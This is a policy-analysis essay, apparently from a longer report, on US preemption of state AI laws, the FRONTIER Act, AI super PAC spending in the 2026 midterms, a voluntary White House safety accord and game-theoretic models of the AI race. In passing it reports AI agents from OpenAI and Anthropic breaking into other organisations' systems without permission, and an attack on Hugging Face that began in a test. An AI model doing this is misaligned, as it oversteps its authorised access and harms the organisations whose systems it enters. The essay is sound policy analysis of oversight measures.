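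Strict federal rules that preempt state law could protect people better than fifty weak state laws, but preempting state laws without setting any federal rules would leave people with almost no protection.

### The case for one national rule

The best argument for preemption is that state duties can contradict each other. A company can meet a strict duty by spending more, but if two duties are incompatible, it has to break one or leave the state. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. At a panel on 1 December 2026, he pointed to online safety laws that require age verification but restrict the personal data a service may collect or keep, even though the service might need that data to verify ages. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI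 Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he added that states may also define AI products differently.

Compliance is also a heavier burden for small firms, and its costs multiply if each state has its own version of a rule. This is a reasonable objection to laws like Colorado's, which apply to many ordinary businesses, but a weak one to the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share most of their text and put their main duties on a few very large developers.

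CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion between 2026 and 2035.

Cheaper government contracts account for $39 billion of this. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion over the decade on professional services such as consulting and accounting. He assumes that AI makes its users 15% more productive, a figure from CCIA's own research, and that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 3%, or $39 billion of the spending. But this calculation is correct only if another 20% of all workers start using AI. If 40% would have used it anyway and uniform rules raised that number by a fifth, another 8% of workers would start, and the saving would be about $16 billion.

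The other $561 billion is tax revenue. Wagener uses a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He assumes the gain builds up steadily and that the Treasury collects its usual 17.3% of it. The estimate is weak because he credits the whole gain to preemption, as if AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years under state laws. If state laws delayed the entire gain by a year, the Treasury would lose about $114 billion by his figures, a fifth of his estimate. Even that would be a very large effect for laws that mostly don't restrict the use of AI at work.

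In another estimate, Wagener put the total at no more than $269 billion. Both figures measure government revenue and savings but not the harm that state laws might prevent, so they can't show whether preemption has a net benefit.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, describes the moratorium as replacing every state law aimed specifically at AI with "essentially nothing".

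Senator Ted Cruz led the effort to pass the moratorium on state AI laws in the Senate. Budget bills can pass there with a simple majority, but only if their provisions concern the budget. After the Senate's adviser on procedure raised concerns, Cruz tied the moratorium more closely to federal money for broadband. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argued that the new text still amounted to a blanket ban. States that kept their AI laws might have risked their share of the full $42.5 billion broadband programme, not just the $500 million the bill would have added. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

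Olson's theory that small groups with large stakes will outmanoeuvre the public doesn't predict a defeat by 98 votes. Peltzman's version fits better because his politician avoids the extremes. A total ban on state laws gives the industry little more than a partial ban would, but it angers people who care about children's safety, fraud or the rights of states. When Republican leaders considered adding preemption to that year's defence bill, the Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas objected, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this attempt failed too.

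President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the broadband money. The Commerce Department was to list the laws it considered onerous (Lennett 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

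An executive order can't displace a state law by itself. Only the Constitution, a federal statute or a regulation authorised by a statute can do that, so the task force has to persuade a court that one of these overrides the state law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). No court had settled the question by the end of November. The order can still weaken state laws, because a legislature may drop a bill that would have survived in court to avoid a lawsuit or a loss of funds.

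In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their zoning powers, rules for their own use of AI, and general laws such as those protecting children and consumers. The White House opposed creating a new federal agency to regulate AI.

### Utah and Connecticut

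The White House also pressured individual legislators. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, had proposed HB 286, a bill much like California's SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and let whistleblowers sue. It would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent.

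On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, and Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it. The letter probably mattered, though Utah's senators may have had their own doubts. Legislators can usually amend a badly drafted bill, so "unfixable" suggests that the administration objected to any state regulation of frontier developers.

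Despite White House opposition to his AI bill, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

The White House had less influence in Connecticut, where Democrats control the legislature, so the industry had to make its own case. The trade association CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May, warning of fragmented regulation. Lamont signed it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The two cases fit Callander's view that an interest group's influence depends on which votes it can deliver. Republican state senators have reason to care what a Republican president wants, but CCIA had little leverage over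 Lamont.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have imposed audits and other duties on the largest developers and, in return, blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who campaigns for AI regulation, as saying that the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed it, predicting that companies would use the preemption clause to challenge many other laws in court.

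Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that rise with a company's size:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks when it releases the model, and must report serious incidents.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also follow a published safety plan and undergo a yearly audit.
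- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending, must also hire a government-licensed body to assess continuously whether it keeps catastrophic risks acceptable.

Fines for breaking these duties could reach $1 million a day for each violation, while California's law caps them at $1 million in total. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which no state can do. The first suspension could last up to 45 days, followed by renewable periods of up to 90 days.

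In exchange, Section 9 would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the section's targets. A federal audit requirement would therefore replace the one in Illinois. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate the companies that use AI.

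Even with this ceiling, the bill would require more of the largest developers than any state does today. But the ceiling would also limit what states can add later, and Fiefia calls three years "a lifetime in AI". If Congress had made SB 53 a federal ceiling in 2025, Illinois couldn't have brought back the audits that California deleted.

A floor has drawbacks too. Because developers usually sell one model nationwide, the strictest large state could in practice set the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. Judges would also have to decide which laws are more protective, which would be unclear if, for example, the federal law required reports of ten kinds of incident within 15 days and a state required reports of only five kinds, but within 24 hours. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested at the December panel that Congress match the strongest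 state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. That would give states less reason to add their own duties.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would have preempted state laws in nearly the same areas as the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's bill, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, before it could block the model. The FRONTIER Act would let the department issue the order first and defend it afterwards.

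If someone is using a model to attack a power grid, a week in court may be too long to wait for an order suspending it. But a government that can suspend a product without a judge could also use that power against a company it dislikes, and a wrongful 45-day suspension could ruin a smaller developer. The FRONTIER Act tries to limit these risks by requiring the department to justify its order at an expedited hearing.

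The draft was weaker on outside evaluators, who would register with the government but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. Banning fees tied to results doesn't remove this incentive, because developers can still rehire lenient evaluators.

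Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite its preemption wording, which it called "not precise enough." The episode is consistent with mixed motives. Anthropic supports more regulation than most of its competitors, but it also has an interest in which regulation Congress chooses.

The table shows how the federal proposals changed.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What would replace them | Outcome by early December 2026 |
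|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific laws, for ten years | Essentially nothing | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits twice a year | Led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | State duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar federal duties, licensed assessors and emergency orders | In committee |
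| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | State duties on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Registered evaluators; a court may block a model | Anthropic promised a revision |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | FRONTIER Act duties and some additions | No bill text |

### What the election money bought

The 2026 midterm elections tested whether concentrated money beats diffuse public opinion. Two networks of super PACs, political funds that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation. The figures come mostly from NDTV Profit.

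| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Donors include | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

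Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Suppose that, without its help, 40 of its 48 candidates would each have had a 97% chance of winning and the other eight a 30% chance each. On average, about 41 would still have won. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

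A donor may still have good reason to back a candidate who is certain to win, because the winner may later take the donor's calls. But this spending doesn't reliably win support on policy. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's race for governor, and he came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

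Contests are more informative when a group's money might have changed the result, and the largest of these was in New York. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

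The side that spent less got the result it wanted, so the race doesn't show that spending more wins elections. Leading the Future may also have gained little in Congress, since Lasher could well vote as Bores would have. The group would benefit more if the prospect of an $8 million campaign against them deterred legislators elsewhere from sponsoring AI laws. But the campaign against Bores also hurt its funders. Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

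The industry lost the competitive November race on which it spent the most. According to Stan, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina (NDTV Profit puts it at more than $4.1 million). She lost the heavily Republican state to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". But Democrats won far beyond their usual territory that year, so she might have lost whatever anyone said about AI.

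The same caution applies to Public First's record. The winning candidates it backed include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier bills, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's 2024 law. A strong Democratic year helped such candidates, and nobody knows how many would have won without the group's money.

The simple version of Olson's theory doesn't predict that people from the same industry will fund both sides. Yet Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit, though Sledge notes that the company barred the use of that money for elections. One explanation is that AI companies' interests differ. A rule might cost one developer $40 million but a competitor only $5 million if the competitor already runs most of the required tests, so the rule would give the competitor an advantage. Amodei and the other donors may also believe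 that AI is dangerous, in which case they resemble the philanthropists who can pay for a large group's advocacy. The donations alone don't show which of these motives the donors had.

### What voters said about AI

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% said the government had done too little, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Most Americans also wanted more regulation when companies were winning concessions in Sacramento and Albany, so public opinion doesn't decide policy unless it affects how people vote.

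An NBC exit poll suggests that AI mattered to voters in November 2026. For 56% of them, AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% chose "crucial" and 33% chose "major". But the question combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills would give the same answer as one worried about rogue AI agents. Voters also ranked the economy, high fuel costs, corruption and the state of democracy higher among their concerns. People can call any number of issues major when pollsters ask about one issue at a time.

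Data centres probably explain much of the 56%. Voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures counted by Ballotpedia and CNBC, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 65% opposed a data centre in their community. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment and only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. People who live next to a planned data centre also differ from the diffuse public of Olson's theory, because they have a lot at stake, know who their neighbours are and can see the building site. No comparable group exists to support audits of developers' safety plans.

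The same survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This makes it more plausible that the issue affected how people voted, but people may also have adopted the view of candidates they already preferred. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, but most of those opponents still voted Republican.

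The national swing to the Democrats makes the effect of AI as an issue harder to isolate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44. Many of the winning Democrats had campaigned against data centres or the AI industry, but Democrats who had said nothing about AI gained from the same swing. The midterms are good evidence that money failed to protect the industry on a visible issue, but much weaker evidence about the industry's power over details that voters never see, such as the late amendments to SB 53.

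### Since the vote

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a minimum standard for state laws instead of a maximum, so states could keep more protective laws. The new version would also extend incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build more capable AI with little human involvement. She has not released the text. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that she might proceed without him.

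More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill on building permits that would give electricity customers some protection from the costs of data centres. The bill had not reached a final vote by mid-November and has little to do with dangerous models. Both parties' House leaders also support adding chip export restrictions to the defence bill.

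Most of the rest has only been promised. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join his party's House leadership in January, wants to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends. The bill would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

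Democratic leaders have promised investigations of AI companies, and other members plan bills ranging from standards for AI agents to a ban on superintelligence. House Democrats haven't decided whether to create a special committee on AI, partly because some incoming committee chairs don't want to lose jurisdiction.

A federal law will still need Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Leading the Future's spokesman also pointed to the 60-vote requirement after the election. The requirement favours his side because opponents of regulation only have to stop a bill. None of the three speakers at the December panel expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

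People who prefer a federal floor might still aim for a ceiling if it is more likely to pass. Suppose existing state laws are worth 10 to the public, a federal law with a ceiling would be worth 30, and one with a floor would be worth 40. If the ceiling has a 40% chance of passing and the floor has a 10% chance, aiming for the ceiling has an expected value of 18 and aiming for the floor 13. The floor is still the better policy in this example, so if Congress passed the ceiling, there would be a gap of 10 between the law it chose and the better one.

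### The three questions

No independent study compared the costs and benefits of the federal proposals. CCIA's estimate is not independent, and its method can't support such a comparison. The Institute for Law & AI's legal analysis of the June draft came closer. It advised Congress not to pass the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The FRONTIER Act proposed narrower preemption than the June draft, and Trahan's November outline went further.

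The case for displacing state laws rested partly on a real design problem, conflicting state rules, which one good federal rule would solve. The moratorium offered no federal rule, so the competing goals of faster growth and a lead over China explain it better than concern about conflicting rules does. The FRONTIER Act's ceiling is easier to defend as a solution to conflicting rules because it would replace the duties it removed.

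New evidence of danger, including the attack on Hugging Face, appeared between the moratorium and the November outline. It may have strengthened support for federal rules, but the main ideas of the FRONTIER Act were already in the June draft. The switch to a federal floor came 16 days after the midterms, which gave lawmakers a lot of information about voters but no new evidence about the models. Politics probably prompted the switch, which may still have improved the bill.

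The Senate blocked the moratorium, which would probably have created a large policy gap. White House pressure may have left a smaller gap in Utah, where a bill similar to California's law died without any public evidence that it would do more harm than good. Congress probably leaves a gap too, because it could lawfully require audits and create an emergency power to suspend a dangerous model, but has done neither. The size of that gap depends mostly on whether officials would recognise a dangerous model in time and use the power only on such models.

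## The White House Accord and the argument from the AI race

Congress had a good opportunity in the summer of 2026 to require audits or create an emergency power over dangerous models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission. The federal government responded on 29 September with a voluntary agreement, which six companies signed at the White House. President Trump had refused to go further, largely because he thought restrictions would make the United States lose its lead over China.

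### A window for policy

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments make major changes when three things coincide: officials regard some condition as a problem, someone has already worked out a proposal, and the political mood favours action. He called such a moment a policy window. A disaster can open one, but it rarely leaves time to design a law from scratch, so people with a proposal ready have the advantage. The window may close because the public loses interest, or because officials have taken some step and feel they have dealt with the problem, even if the step achieved little.

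Lawmakers had proposals ready in 2026. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that predated the attack on Hugging Face. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act as a response to the attack. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) lists several later proposals, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar.

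| Proposal | Main requirement | Power to stop a model | Stage in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports, licensed assessors | Yes, in an emergency | In a House committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut systems down | Yes | Introduced in the House |
| Senate draft | Developers must design products to prevent catastrophe | Yes, but developers could go to court | No published text |
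| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | Guidelines only | Announced |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced AI until a regulator sets rules | Yes, through the ban | Announced |

Only the Sanders–Casar bill would have deliberately slowed the whole industry. The others mostly concerned checks on developers and the power to stop a particular model.

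The leading companies did not form the united opposition that Stigler's theory would predict. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay asking for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, relays a report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing parts of the FRONTIER Act. On 16 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other organisations in asking the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

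Congress had little time, though. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, and the House had one week left before breaking until after the midterms. Its committees were also slow. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte and Trahan had split their June draft into 11 bills because a single bill might have had to pass through eight committees. The House Science Committee had approved its share by September, but none had reached the floor, and the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in another committee.

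### What the companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Its title uses the name that Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt for AI on the same day. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks that each company promises to put in place:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems.
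2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the signatories. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

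Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and sets no penalties. Each company picks its own auditor, and there is no common testing method. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their auditors' findings or report incidents to the government. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

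The first two layers depend on a company listening to its own staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that is accurate, another internal team would add little unless someone outside the company also saw its warnings.

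The accord's main advantage over a law is that it can start quickly. Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they set. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those controls are due, and the companies "will aim" to have held a first meeting of the board committee. The auditors would therefore start about a year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. As of early December, none of these deadlines has passed, so there is no record of compliance yet.

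People who welcomed the accord disagreed about what should come next. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu reads this as treating the job as done. If Congress takes Sacks's view, the accord will have closed Kingdon's window. The midterms made that less likely by changing who controls Congress. Lau and colleagues report that in November a group of business leaders called for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and a federal power to halt models that pose a catastrophic risk.

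### The official reasons

On 14 September, two weeks before the signing, Trump gave his reasons for rejecting new restrictions. MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reports that he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and warned that restrictions would damage economic growth and please China.

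The claim about existing powers has some support. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the administration had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, so it could evidently act against a model without a new law. But officials can use such powers only if they learn of a danger in time, and according to ARI's letter, companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. A duty to report such incidents would make the existing powers more useful.

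Vice President JD Vance asked why the leading companies wanted regulation, and *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he called their request a "Trojan horse". His suspicion fits Yandle's story of the bootleggers and the Baptists. It is a sensible reason to check whether a bill would shut out smaller competitors, but a poor reason for an agreement under which the same companies supervise themselves. *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (IANS, 2026) reports that he still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on some rules that would address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China.

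### The race as a game

The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) calls it a national security imperative for the United States to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. Someone can hold this view and still believe that advanced AI is dangerous. If the United States slowed down to make its models safer and China didn't, China would build the dangerous models anyway, perhaps with less care, and gain the military and economic advantages of having them first. This would leave the United States weaker and the world hardly any safer.

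A simple game shows how this works. The lead is worth 10 to the country that wins it. If both countries move at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one races, it wins. A catastrophe would subtract 20 from each country's result. Its probability is 10% if both go slowly, 25% if one races and 30% if both race. If both go slowly, each gains 5 on average from its chance of winning the lead and loses 2 on average from the risk of catastrophe, which leaves 3. The table gives the American result first and the Chinese result second.

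| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, −5 | −1, −1 |

Whether or not China races, the United States does better by racing, and the same is true for China. So both race and end up with −1, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the United States slows down alone, the risk falls only from 30% to 25%, while the American result falls from −1 to −5.

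The game is about pace, which many safety rules barely affect. When both countries race, the United States gains 0.2 from a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe and 0.1 from a one-point increase in its chance of winning. It would therefore benefit from adopting a rule alone that lowered the risk from 30% to 27%, if the rule reduced its chance of winning by less than six points. The argument from the race is strong against a pause by one country but much weaker against audits or incident reports.

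### Gan's model of competing labs

Companies also race, but a government can impose a rule on all the companies in its territory at once. In the November preprint *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimates how much difference such a rule would make under one set of assumptions.

Three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a research share, the part of its computing power that goes into making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

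A lab that moves faster has learned less about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, which raises the hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future value of all three, but each lab counts only its own loss, a third of the total. Arriving early also helps a lab win a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. If all three labs are level, each has a 33% chance of winning, but a lab a year ahead of the other two has a 55% chance.

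Now consider whether a lab would accept one more month of delay. The month costs it 0.25% because its income arrives later and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. It counts only a third of the danger it avoids, so it will wait only if the month reduces the industry's hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In Gan's notation the lab waits if

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here V is how much a month's delay reduces the hazard, N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the strength of the advantage from arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%.

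A common rule sets one research share for every lab. Since all three labs then arrive together, none loses the prize by delaying, and the rule reflects the whole hazard. One more month of delay is worthwhile whenever V is at least r, or 0.25%. The common rule therefore slows development long after racing labs would have stopped waiting. The table shows the results, with takeoff periods in the second and third rows calculated from Gan's formula.

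| Arrangement | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab holds back, the others respond | 0.06% and 35% | 69 and 20 months | 57% |
| All labs put 25% into safety but still race | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without that limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

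If the common rule also made every lab put 25% of its computing power into safety, the probability would fall to 4.1%.

The labs still finish with a research share of only 0.06% because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months a lab would have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start, so 0.06% of it would exceed its entire starting amount.

### How far to trust the numbers

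These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend 50% of their computing power on research. The model produces only the figures for other arrangements, and these change with the inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, which prevents 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. If that probability is below about 12%, the labs would not choose the assumed pace at any strength of contest.

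Whether delay helps depends on what researchers learn while they wait. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the ordinary rate removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. If researchers learned nothing, a slower takeoff would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs. An opponent of slowing down can therefore accept Gan's mathematics but reject this assumption. The calculation also leaves out what customers gain from better AI and what foreign rivals might do.

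Competition also favours speed in other models. Gan reports that Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety toward speed. In Gan's own model, each new lab brings its own computing power, and the race still gets faster. Two labs would put 11% into research, three would put in 50%, and four would reach the maximum of 95%. This result depends partly on his assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own hazard, research shares can fall as labs enter, though total risk still rises in the cases he tested.

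### Why the accord leaves the pace unchanged

An audit can make a lab more careful, but it doesn't change the 2.75% that the lab loses by waiting a month. It may even lead the lab to speed up, because better safety work leaves less danger to avoid by waiting. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs increase their research share from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe still falls by 21 percentage points, which is more than one lab achieves by almost stopping its research.

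Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, and that turning its four layers into law wouldn't either. This is a fair criticism of anyone who offers the accord as a substitute for Amodei's slowdown, but not of audits themselves, which in the model could still save many lives without changing the pace of the race. Gan doesn't estimate whether the accord's audits would lead companies to do more or better safety work.

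Restraint by one lab achieves little because the others keep most of their reasons to hurry. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. This achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A promise by all three wouldn't hold either, since each would gain by breaking it. This supports what the president's side says about slowing down alone, though the result is about companies rather than countries.

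Gan also finds that, even with no limit in place, labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they immediately published every discovery about capabilities, because no lab could get ahead by rushing. The result shows how much of the hurry comes from the hope of being first. But a government couldn't adopt this as a policy right away, because real publication comes with delays, companies keep their most valuable findings secret, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

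### Does safety cost the lead, and what is the lead worth?

Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes two premises of the race argument. The first is that safety rules slow innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules can speed it up by reducing uncertainty about liability. The second is that faster development makes a country more secure. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that a lead of a few months does not justify permanently losing safeguards. Weak safeguards can also damage national security directly by making it easier for attackers to build weapons or spread false information.

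Suppose the lead is worth 4 instead of 10. If both countries slow down, each gets 0, while a country that races alone gets −1, so neither wants to race if it expects the other to slow down. If both race, each gets −4, while a country that slows down alone gets −5, so each still races if it expects the other to. The incentives are the same if the lead is worth 10 and the loss from a catastrophe is 50. In games like this, the outcome can depend on what each country believes about the other, and talks have a better chance of working.

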